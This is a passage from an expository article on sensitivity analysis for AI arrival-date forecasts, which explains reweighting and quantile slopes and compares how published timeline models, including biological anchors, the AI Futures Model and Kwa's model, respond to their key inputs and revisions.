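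Sueur and colleagues tested their index on a component in a power plant's hydraulic system. The component could get hot enough in some incidents to weaken, and they wanted to estimate the 95th percentile of its peak temperature. Nine physical constants in the model were uncertain. The researchers had no data to fit distributions, only upper and lower bounds from experts, so they gave each constant a uniform distribution between its bounds. To see how much this choice mattered, they moved each constant's mean through 100 values, up to one standard deviation either way, and calculated every new percentile from the same 1,000 runs. Doing 1,000 new runs for each of the 900 changes would have taken 900,000 runs.

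One input stood out because lowering its mean raised the 95th percentile by up to 4%. Raising an input's mean increased the percentile for four of the nine inputs and reduced it for the other five. Timeline forecasters are in a similar position because many of their intervals also come from judgement, and someone else could reasonably have chosen different ones.

However, moving only the mean can miss important changes, such as a wider interval that shifts the 10th percentile but not the median. Gauchy and colleagues therefore try many distributions with different means and spreads, all equally far from the original, and report the largest shift in each direction. They applied this method to simulations of a coolant leak in a nuclear reactor.

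R Documentation's *Perturbed-Law based sensitivity Indices (PLI) for quantile* describes a function that does the basic version of this calculation from a table of inputs and outputs, and can also calculate confidence intervals. The function has no lognormal option, so a forecaster would have to enter the logarithms of lognormal inputs and treat them as normally distributed.

### Effective sample size

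Reweighting loses accuracy when a few runs carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single run dominates. *Reconstructing and resampling* (Ashton, 2025), a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers, gives a simple way to predict it. If a bell curve moves by d standard deviations, the effective sample size is the number of runs multiplied by e^(−d²).

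Cutting months per doubling by 20% moves its logarithm by 0.223, or 0.41 standard deviations, and leaves an effective share of 84%, or about 4,200 of the 5,000 runs. Halving months per doubling moves the logarithm by 1.28 standard deviations and leaves an effective share of 19%, or about 970 runs. Cutting it to a quarter leaves about seven effective runs.

These figures describe the runs as a whole and can overstate the accuracy of an early percentile. After the 20% cut, the reweighted 10th percentile is as accurate as one from about 2,500 fresh runs. After the halving, it is as accurate as one from about 250, because only about 42 of the original runs have an arrival date before the new 10th percentile of 13.4 months. The reweighted 90th percentile after the 20% cut is as accurate as one from 7,500 fresh runs, because it moves into a region where the original simulation had more runs.

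Gauchy and colleagues stop increasing a change once fewer than ten runs lie beyond the new percentile. The halving passes this test, but the cut to a quarter fails because only one run is expected before the new 10th percentile. Ashton describes another check, which fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate how heavy their tail is. The estimates should be reliable if the resulting number, called k-hat, is below 0.5, but they are unstable or badly biased if it is above 0.7.

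Widening an interval is riskier than moving it, because widening gives the largest weights to the most extreme runs. In the example, if the new interval for months per doubling is wider than about 1.9–13.3, the weights have infinite variance and the effective sample size does not stabilize, however many runs there are.

Reweighting fails completely when the new estimate lies outside the old range, because no runs used values there. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of using draws from a bell curve to study values more than five standard deviations above its mean. Ten million draws would include about three such values. The problem is worse for a sub-estimate that the model treats as exact. Every superexponential run of Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 model used a rate of 10%, so reweighting those runs cannot show what happens at 5%.

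The effective sample size doesn't always reveal this failure. Suppose the old estimate made every value from 3 to 8 months per doubling equally likely, and the new one extends the range down to 2. Every existing run gets the same weight, 5/6, so the effective sample size is the full 5,000 and no percentile moves, even though the new estimate makes early arrival more likely. The analyst has to compare the two ranges and rerun the model if the new one extends beyond the old.

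### Averaging slopes near the percentile

For a small change in a sub-estimate, one set of runs can give a percentile's slope, the amount it moves per unit of change. Suppose companies add a fixed testing period to every doubling. Lengthening that period by a month delays a run's arrival by one month for each doubling it needs, so the run's slope is its number of doublings. By the quantile-sensitivity identity, the slope of the 10th percentile is the average number of doublings among runs that arrive on the 10th-percentile date.

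The analyst averages the number of doublings over runs that arrive near the percentile, because no run arrives exactly at it. In the example, about 210 of the 5,000 runs arrive near the 10th percentile, between 25 and 29 months from now. They need 10.1 doublings on average, with a standard error of 0.2, so adding three days (0.1 months) to every doubling delays the 10th percentile by about a month. At the 90th percentile the average is 15.3 doublings, and the delay is about a month and a half.

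Hong shows that the slope of the single run at the percentile, the 500th of 5,000, is right on average but doesn't become more accurate as the number of runs grows. In the example, the number of doublings in that one run has a standard deviation of 2.8. Hong therefore splits the runs into batches, takes the slope of the run at the percentile in each batch, and averages these slopes. With 50 batches of 100 runs, the standard error would be about 0.4.

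Liu and Hong (2009), in *Kernel Estimation of Quantile Sensitivities*, improve on this by averaging the slopes of all the runs in a window around the percentile, giving the closest runs the most weight. A wide window includes runs whose slopes may differ from those at the percentile, while a narrow one leaves too few runs. Because the window has to narrow as the number of runs grows, halving the error takes nearly six times as many runs, compared with the usual four times and more than eight times for Hong's batches.

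If the model has no simple formula for a run's slope, the analyst can change the input slightly, rerun each row with the same draws, and divide the change in arrival time by the change in the input. She should use one of the other two methods for scenario weights and for large changes.

### What to report

A reader needs four things to interpret or repeat the result:

- which percentile moved, and its value before and after
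- which number changed, from what to what, including whether the change moved a median, one end of an interval or a scenario weight
- what the analyst held fixed, including the spread of the changed sub-estimate and any sub-estimates correlated with it
- how much simulation noise the shift contains, with the method, the number of runs and, for reweighting, the effective sample size

For the 20% cut, a complete report could be: "Lowering the median months per doubling from 5 to 4, with its log standard deviation and the number of doublings held fixed, moves the 10th percentile from 26.9 to 21.5 months (standard error of the shift 0.08 months; 5,000 runs with shared draws)." The standard error covers only simulation noise. More runs would shrink it but would not reduce the uncertainty about the estimate of five months per doubling.

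## What published AI timeline models depend on most

Published timeline models differ mainly in how they measure the progress still needed to reach a milestone. The oldest ones measure it in computing power and estimate how much is needed from the human brain. Forecasts made this way can shift by decades. According to the AI Futures Project, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

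Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020) is the best-known later version. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a system comparable to the brain, allowed for future improvements in algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2050. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, modest changes in the biological estimates can move the model's dates by decades.

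A forecast is less sensitive to the estimated compute requirement when effective compute grows faster. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If it doubles every year, a 1,000-fold increase in the requirement delays the milestone by ten years. If it grows 13-fold a year, roughly the rate that METR's Thomas Kwa assumed for early 2026, the same increase delays it by 2.7 years.

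Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) starts from a similar requirement but lets AI take over research tasks gradually, which speeds up the remaining progress. Its distinctive input is the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. The same 2026 review finds that the rate and ceiling of automation affect the output most. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports 10,000 simulation runs, then repeats them with a more aggressive distribution for one input, the compute needed to automate all productive tasks. It also ranks the parameters by importance, though Epoch calls this ranking superficial.

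Davidson's original settings gave an arrival date of 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Correcting the speed of progress therefore moved the date about a decade earlier, without any new evidence about the brain.

Epoch's Direct Approach, also from 2023, based its compute estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. The scaling law describes how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The approach estimates how long a text the model can write before a judge could reliably tell it from a human's. That length is inversely proportional to the model's error above the unavoidable minimum. If this excess error falls as compute to the power 0.15, writing ten times as much convincing text takes 10^(1/0.15), or about 4.6 million, times the compute. At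 a power of 0.18, it takes about 360,000 times the compute, so a small change in the fitted exponent changes the requirement by a factor of 13. Epoch's researchers later tried to replicate the DeepMind scaling law behind the forecast and found problems with the published fit.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of AI and the wider economy, identifies the "FLOP gap" as the main factor in how fast automation proceeds. (FLOP are the arithmetic operations in a training run.) With a narrow gap, AI can do a large share of tasks soon after it crosses a threshold, while a wide gap means automation needs far more compute before it accelerates. The compute needed for full automation also matters. Economic inputs such as the discount rate can change the pace too, because a planner in the model decides how much to invest in AI. The model's median parameters give human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI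 Futures Project.

### How time horizon sets the date in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 bases its compute requirement on METR's time-horizon trend instead of the brain. It first calculates how effective compute would grow if only humans did the research, and uses this to convert the trend over time into a trend over effective compute. It then extends the trend until the time horizon reaches the level the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the requirement for that milestone.

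Next, the model fits a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute. Today's coding uplift and the Automated Coder each fix one point on the curve. A simulation of compute, researchers and software progress then estimates when effective compute will reach the required level.

The "doubling difficulty growth factor" is the ratio of the progress needed for one doubling of the time horizon to the progress needed for the previous doubling. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, a lower value gives superexponential growth, and a higher value makes each doubling harder than the last.

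A simplified calculation shows why this factor matters so much. It assumes an illustrative starting time horizon of half an hour, a present doubling time of 5.5 months (Lifland's median), and effective compute that grows at a constant rate. Each entry is the number of months until the Automated Coder arrives.

| Difficulty growth factor | Required horizon: 1 working year | Required horizon: 125 working years |
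|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 39 | 48 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 68 |
| 1.00 | 66 | 104 |
| 1.05 | 87 | 167 |

The right-hand column uses Lifland's median requirement, which takes about 19 doublings to reach. The factor applies again at every doubling, so a small change in it has a large effect over 19 doublings. Raising the factor from 0.90 to 1.00 adds 57 months, whereas a 10% longer present doubling time would add only five months at a factor of 0.90 and ten at 1.00.

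Slower growth in later years widens the difference. Suppose the growth rate of effective compute halves after four years. With a factor of 0.90, the Automated Coder arrives at 47.5 months, just before the slowdown. With exponential growth, about ten doublings remain at that point, and each now takes 11 months, so the total wait grows from 104 months to 160.

METR reported that setting this parameter to 1 could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Another user of the website tried the same setting and got 2042, and with Kokotajlo's other inputs it gives 2034. The effect evidently depends on the other inputs, as the table would suggest. One of the model's builders added that the parameter can exceed 1, which can make the date arbitrarily late.

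Errors in METR's measurements matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or between six and seven months at Lifland's starting pace. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, equivalent to two or three months at the same pace.

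The reanalysis did not test whether stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the estimated doubling time could be wrong. Correcting the past data would still not show how much progress a doubling will need once AI is working on year-long projects. It is also unclear what a time horizon of several years means. A longer project involves more details and more interaction with other people, so Kwa asked whether the AI would have to manage with less feedback than a human employee gets.

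### Several inputs that act through one number

The model's builders published a basic sensitivity analysis and chose the five main sliders on their website to match the most influential parameters. In a separate summary, Kwa writes that the arrival date of the Automated Coder is very sensitive to the difficulty growth factor, the present doubling time and the required time horizon.

In the model, all three uncertainties affect the same quantity, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The website test described earlier supports this, because changing two different inputs delayed the Automated Coder to almost the same date and gave the same wait for superintelligence. The first two rows below show these results. The commenter who ran the test also tried two other combinations.

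| Changed inputs | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty growth factor 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longest required horizon, factor 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| Longest required horizon, factor 0.95, doubling time 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

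The waits are almost identical. The commenter couldn't reach 2040 by raising only the required horizon, even to the slider's maximum. This is consistent with the small difference between 39 and 48 months in the top row of the earlier table. A higher compute requirement also flattens the automation curve, so the routes may not always match exactly.

An analyst with a direct way to estimate the required effective compute could ignore all three inputs. When a reader complained about the role of time horizons, the builders replied that they could have set the requirement another way, for example with biological anchors, and would have liked to, but ran out of time before the launch.

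The most influential inputs are different for the period after the Automated Coder. There, the model depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Whether taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on a ratio. If β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and m is the number of doublings in research taste per doubling of effective compute, then each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes

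2^(β ÷ m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's December medians were β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which gives 1.21, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations the number was below 1, and progress accelerated.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research taste with that of human experts, suggests faster improvement. The value of the systems' research taste has recently doubled every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of general capability, compared with about every 8 points under Kokotajlo's parameters. Substituting the 4.6-point figure raises the share of simulations with this kind of acceleration from 51% to 88%. If m rose in the same proportion in Lifland's December medians, the multiplier would fall from 1.21 to 0.83.

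*TasteVal* describes these results as naive extrapolations, and they assume that a recent, steeper trend continues. They also concern what happens after the Automated Coder arrives, so this parameter matters little for forecasting the arrival date. It is probably the first parameter to study when estimating how much time will remain after that date.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was far more sensitive to time horizon than it should be. In February 2026 METR published his eight-parameter alternative, which leaves time horizon out. It forecasts when 99% of AI research and development will be automated. The median is late 2032 in one part of the note and mid-2032 in another.

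The model has three equations:

- research output = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ
- growth rate of S = research output ÷ S^β
- f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × ln(C × S ÷ E)))

L is human labour, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the share of work that AI can automate. The first equation divides L by 1 − f because the people who remain concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder software improvements get. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and v controls how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.

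Kwa assumed that AI never automates quite all of the work, that extra effort on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and that nothing makes capabilities grow superexponentially. He considered these assumptions conservative. The model also treats research taste and coding as one skill, so it is of little use for predicting what happens after full automation.

Kwa plotted the median year of 99% automation against each parameter, drawing the others at random from their distributions so that the results would not depend on a single baseline, as they do in ordinary one-at-a-time analysis. The parameters 1/v (the slowness of automation) and β delayed the date most, and the others had modest effects.

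1/v is important because, in the automation equation, it determines how much effective compute must grow to increase automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67 for Kwa's 1/v range of 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 40% to 99% requires multiplying effective compute by that factor five times. For early 2026, Kwa assumed that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The next table shows what the increase from 40% to 99% requires if those rates continue.

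| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Years at 13-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,800 times | 2.9 |
| 2.85 | 1.5 million times | 5.6 |
| 4.2 | 1.3 billion times | 8.2 |

Varying 1/v across its range therefore moves the arrival date by more than five years. Kwa was also unsure how much of the work AI had automated by January 2026, and gave a range of 25% to 50%. With 1/v at its middle value, that range moves the date by only 1.2 years.

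The effect of β grows as software improves. Once software efficiency has grown 1,000-fold, maintaining the same rate of improvement takes eight times the original research output if β is 0.3 and 1,000 times if β is 1, the two ends of Kwa's range. In his simulations, however, a β of 0.9 gives a median of 2034. The median reaches 2036 only when 1/v exceeds about 3.6, and Kwa concluded that later dates would require both β and 1/v to be high.

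The labour share, α ÷ (α + ζ), which determines how much research depends on people rather than compute, has a small effect. Kwa's explanation is that labour and compute are both growing quickly. Suppose automation rises from 40% to 90% over three years while the human workforce doubles annually. Effective labour grows 48-fold, and compute grows about 18-fold. If α + ζ is 0.9, research output rises 15-fold with a labour share of 0.12, the bottom of Kwa's range, and 18-fold with a share of 0.35, the top. If both inputs grew by the same factor, the labour share would make no difference. It would matter much more if one of them stopped growing.

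Kwa's plot shows medians, so it cannot tell a reader what determines the 10th percentile. The note itself contains a disagreement that shows the difference. David Rein, another METR researcher, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which removes the fastest part of Kwa's range. Kwa used triangular distributions, in which the probability falls in a straight line from a peak to zero at each end. If the peak is in the middle of the range and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, Rein's range has these effects:

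| | Kwa's range | Rein's range | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4.1 years | 5.0 years | 11 months |
| Median | 5.6 years | 6.1 years | 7 months |
| 90th percentile | 7.0 years | 7.3 years | 3 months |

(These figures vary only 1/v and leave out the feedback from automation, so they are not outputs of Kwa's full model.)

Triangular distributions also assign zero probability to values outside the chosen range. This may partly explain why one of the AI Futures Model's builders thought Kwa's simulations gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation arriving before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than his own model implied.

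They disagreed about whether measurements of uplift can narrow the forecast. Kwa argued that existing estimates are already evidence against 2049. An uplift of 1.6x at the start of 2026 means that AI had automated 1 − 1 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%, of the work. If the figure was at most 20% a year earlier, automation is spreading too quickly to take until 2049. Kwa calculated that AI would automate essentially all coding by the time it reached a 14-year horizon, well short of Lifland's 125 years, and that the date should fall before about 2045. The 1.6x was an outdated number from the model's website. The correct value of 1.8x implies that AI had automated 44% of the work, which makes the curve about a third steeper and strengthens Kwa's argument.

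The builder replied that hardly anyone knew the current uplift or its trend. That objection was fair in February, because a slope based on one guess about 2025 and another about 2026 is unreliable, especially when changing one of them by 0.2x makes so much difference.

### Three ways to anchor the milestone

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had accepted much of the criticism. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge", citing the disputes over the required horizon and over how superexponential the trend should be. The new version of the model has three ways to set the required effective compute, and each forecaster assigns a weight to each.

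Coding uplift gets the most weight. The forecaster supplies the present uplift and the time it takes "uplift minus 1" to double. These two numbers and an assumption about how coding tasks vary in difficulty determine the whole automation curve. The forecaster can then read the date of the Automated Coder from the curve without choosing a required time horizon. The project still expects uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially, but considers this much less important than superexponential growth in time horizons.

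The revenue method extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a year's progress at the August 2026 pace. The forecasters expect slower growth, with medians of five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, assuming that an Automated Coder corresponds to ten times as much revenue delays its arrival by 14 to 17 months. Nobody knows the right revenue to within a factor of two or three, so an error of several months seems unavoidable. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and neither is strong evidence of whether AI can replace programmers.

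Time horizon remains as the third method because it is easier to measure than uplift, but it can no longer dominate the forecast. If a forecaster gives it a weight of 20%, a change to the difficulty growth factor can move the overall chance of arrival by any date at most 20 percentage points. Such a change could still move the 90th percentile a great deal, because a few points of probability there can shift the date by decades.

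All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since the methods rely on different data. But one person chose all the inputs, and the methods share the same projections for compute and labour. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his parameters.

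The August forecasts for the Automated Coder show how differently the three forecasters' percentiles responded to their different inputs and adjustments.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 10th percentiles are within five months of one another, their medians within 26 months, and their 90th percentiles more than forty years apart. Some of the agreement at the 10th percentile is unavoidable, because those dates fall only a few months after the forecast. Even so, measured from mid-August, Lifland's 10th percentile is about twice as far away as Kokotajlo's.

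These dates also include adjustments that the forecasters made by hand. Brendan Halstead's model output gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he cut it to 60%, mostly because of things the model might have missed. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, citing possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. An adjustment of that size probably matters more than most of the 33 parameters, and a sensitivity analysis of those parameters won't show its effect.

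### The November 2026 update

The latest update changes the milestone to the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues kept their August model but discarded every simulation that did not match one new estimate, that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The median arrival date in the remaining simulations is February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave a 50% chance of this milestone before 2029.

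The result depends heavily on that number. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplied the rate of progress by 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. If AI caused only 40% of the acceleration, the central estimate would be 1.3.

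Karthik Tadepalli questions that attribution in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, the AI Futures Model should keep many of the slower runs it discarded. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the 80% estimate, according to Mother Jones, but outsiders cannot check it because of Anthropic's redactions.

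Filtering also relies on a small and unusual set of runs. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would pass. Those runs have extreme parameter values, and their later behaviour depends on parts of the model its builders had little reason to check. When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because starting higher in May means slower growth since then.

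Simpler extrapolations give somewhat later dates than the filtered model. Projecting the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and projecting employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. Another method extrapolates how much AI's effect on software research grows with each point on the capabilities index. It gives December 2027 if Anthropic's self-reported figures are right, or July 2027 if AI had no meaningful effect until a year ago. Assuming a smaller effect in the past gives an earlier date because the same acceleration must then have happened in less time.

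Tadepalli's other objection concerns the next milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their model assumes the same kind of progress continues from superhuman research to general expertise, whereas people with longer timelines often expect a delay while AI gathers data in other fields. METR's findings provide no evidence about that step, so they can affect the later date only through an assumption in the model.

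### What the models agree on

The dates in the next table are not directly comparable because the milestones differ and the forecasts are from different years. The last column gives the input that the sources single out for each model.

| Model | Milestone | Central date | Most influential input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 | Compute needed, based on the brain |
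| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | Human-level AI | 2040, earlier with new data | Speed and extent of automation |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Human-level AI | 2034 | Gap between first and full automation |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 with Lifland's inputs | Difficulty growth factor |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 | Slowness of automation, and β |

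In every model, much of the uncertainty comes from converting something measurable into the ability to do real work. Cotra converted brain estimates into a compute requirement, and the AI Futures Model converts a time horizon into an Automated Coder. Kwa removed the time horizon but still needed 1/v, which converts effective compute into automated tasks. The conversion is easier to see in this simpler model, but it is no easier to estimate.

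This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Davidson and *GATE* based their compute requirement on the method used in biological anchors, the AI Futures Model built on how those two model research, and Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Model. If AI research responds to automation in a way none of these equations allows for, the later models could all be wrong.

Kwa believes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His sensitivity plot cannot test the effect of a stall, because it treats the future growth of compute as a fixed input. In the simplified version with 1/v at 2.85, stopping compute growth at the start of 2029 delays 99% automation by a year and a half, more than the date moves when the estimate of present automation is varied across its whole range.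 Even this delay assumes that software would keep improving fivefold a year without any new hardware for experiments.

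## Explaining why a published forecast moved

When forecasters publish a new arrival date, they have often changed several estimates and some of the model's equations at once. An analyst explaining the shift does sensitivity analysis in reverse, starting from the result and working out how much each change contributed to it.

In May 2025, a month after publishing the AI 2027 forecast with Jurkovic, Lifland explained why its medians had moved. His revisions delayed the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. They delayed the median of the other method, which adds up gaps after RE-Bench, by 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030. The forecast's appendix lists how many months each revision moved the two medians.

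| Change | Time-horizon method | Gap method |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Chance of superexponential growth rises with the time horizon | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
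| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings get shorter | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of the listed effects | +21 | +13 |
| Actual change | +18 | +15 |

The largest effect comes from changing an unstated assumption in the April model, that if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the May version, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same amount of progress, so the speedup from a constant boost fades over time.

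An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the total effort so far is 1 unit, and people will add 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over the next four years, which doubles the total every year. If AI doubles each year's addition, the total grows from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31. That is just under five doublings, compared with four without AI and the eight that the April model would give.

The second row has opposite signs in the two columns because the methods start from different time horizons. In April the time-horizon method started from 15 minutes and the gap method from the longer horizon of an AI that had mastered RE-Bench, but both used the same probability of superexponential growth. Making that probability depend on the horizon therefore affected the two methods differently.

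The new schedules for staff and computing power had no effect on the time-horizon method's median but delayed the other median by about six months. Timing probably explains the difference. The April model already slowed the growth of research staff from about 2028 and of computing power from 2029, and the time-horizon median was earlier than both dates.

### Why the effects don't add up

Together, the listed effects are three months larger than the actual change in one method and two months smaller in the other. Lifland attributes these differences to simulation noise. He ran 5,000 simulations for each effect and considered the resulting medians accurate only to within a month or two.

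The usual formula for the standard error of a percentile supports him. If the time-horizon forecast is roughly lognormal, 5,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.65 months for its April median and 1.05 months for its May median. The difference between two independent medians has a standard error of 0.9 to 1.5 months. A sum of seven such differences would typically be off by two to four months, so noise alone could explain both discrepancies.

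More runs would reduce the noise, but the effects still might not add up, because the size of each one can depend on which other changes the analyst has already made. Suppose a forecaster using the two-factor example raises the doublings needed from 12 to 15 and the months per doubling from 5 to 6. The wait grows from 60 months to 90. How much of the extra 30 months comes from each change depends on the order:

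| | Doublings changed first | Months per doubling changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed, 12 to 15 | +15 | +18 | +16.5 |
| Months per doubling, 5 to 6 | +15 | +12 | +13.5 |
| Total | +30 | +30 | +30 |

Three extra doublings add 15 months at the old pace of five months per doubling and 18 months at the new pace of six. The disputed three months are the three extra doublings multiplied by the one extra month per doubling, so they arise only because both estimates rose.

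An analyst who tests each change separately on the old forecast finds effects of 15 and 12 months, which add up to 27, less than the actual change of 30. If she starts from the new forecast and reverses each change separately, she finds 18 and 15, which add up to 33. The separate effects can therefore add up to less or more than the actual change, even if the simulation has no noise.

Making the changes in sequence guarantees the correct total, but assigns the disputed months to whichever change comes last. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley effects do for variance, keeps the total correct and removes the dependence on order. The 16.5 months are a fair share of the delay, not a prediction of how far the forecast would move if the forecaster reversed only that change.

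Lifland's seven changes can be applied in 5,040 different orders, but the analyst needs only 128 versions of the model, one for each combination of old and new settings. At 5,000 runs per version, that is 640,000 runs in total. Using the same random draws in every version would also remove much of the noise.

He probably did not calculate the listed effects by making the changes one after another and measuring each from the previous simulation's median. If he had, each intermediate median would have been added once and subtracted once in the total, so the noise would have cancelled and the effects would have added up to the actual change, apart from rounding.

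### What a table of medians leaves out

The May revisions moved other parts of the time-horizon forecast by very different amounts.

| | April 2025 | May 2025 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6 months |
| Most likely year | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| Median | August 2027 | February 2029 | 18 months |
| 90th percentile | 2039 | 2052 | 13 years |

The 90th percentile moved almost nine times as far as the median, partly because it was much later to begin with. Measured from April 2025, the time until arrival roughly doubled at both the 10th and 90th percentiles and grew by about 60% at the median. The shift was fairly even in proportional terms, but it makes the forecast very different for anyone planning for the 2040s.

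The table of effects doesn't show which revisions caused the 13-year shift in the 90th percentile. The two schedules with no effect on the median are obvious candidates, since they slow growth for a decade in a run that arrives in 2039 but not at all in one that arrives in 2027. An analyst could find out by recording the 90th percentile in each of the 128 versions.

The gap method's 10th percentile moved only two months, from December 2025 to February 2026. Its 90th percentile is now 2095, but the April forecast listed it as "later than 2050", so nobody can calculate the delay from the published figures.

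### Five years later at median inputs

By December 2025 the forecasters had replaced the April model with the AI Futures Model. To explain the difference, AI Futures Project set every input in each model to Lifland's median. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The project divides these five years as follows:

| Cause | Delay |
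|---|---|
| Revised parameter estimates | about 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI research automation before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff | about 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as an input to software progress | about 1 year |

Observed AI progress accounts for only 0.6 years of the five-year delay, because time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old medians implied. The project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. If revised growth projections count as inputs, about two years of the delay come from new inputs and three from new equations.

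The size of the shift also depends on which version of the old model the analyst starts from. The April model with exponential growth in time horizons gave September 2028, so the delay measured from that version is only three and a quarter years. The project started from the superexponential version because the new model's median inputs also make growth superexponential.

Adding these five years to May's 18 months would count some of the change twice, because both comparisons start from the April model and include the correction for diminishing returns. An effect measured in one comparison also doesn't carry over directly to the other. That correction moved the median by 13 months in May, but in December it was only part of the "about 2 years" for research automation. The rest came from lower estimates of how much AI helps before it reaches the milestone, and a coding error accounted for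 half of that part.

On its own, the coding error moved the forecast by nine months in the April model. If every figure carried over, diminishing returns would contribute 13 months and the lower estimates of AI's help would contribute 18, for a total of 31 months instead of about 24. Applying the changes in a different order, rounding to whole years, and using median inputs instead of the median of the simulations could all contribute to the discrepancy.

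The forecasters' own views moved less than the model's output. According to AI Futures Project's January 2026 post, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 in April 2025 and later moved to December 2030. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. It reached 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new model.

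### The nine-month error

The coding error concerned how quickly AI's contribution to research grows. At Lifland's medians, the multiplier on algorithmic progress had to rise from 1.1 to 8.5, and the program filled in the values between. Lifland intended the amount above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier. Halfway through, the two versions give

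- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

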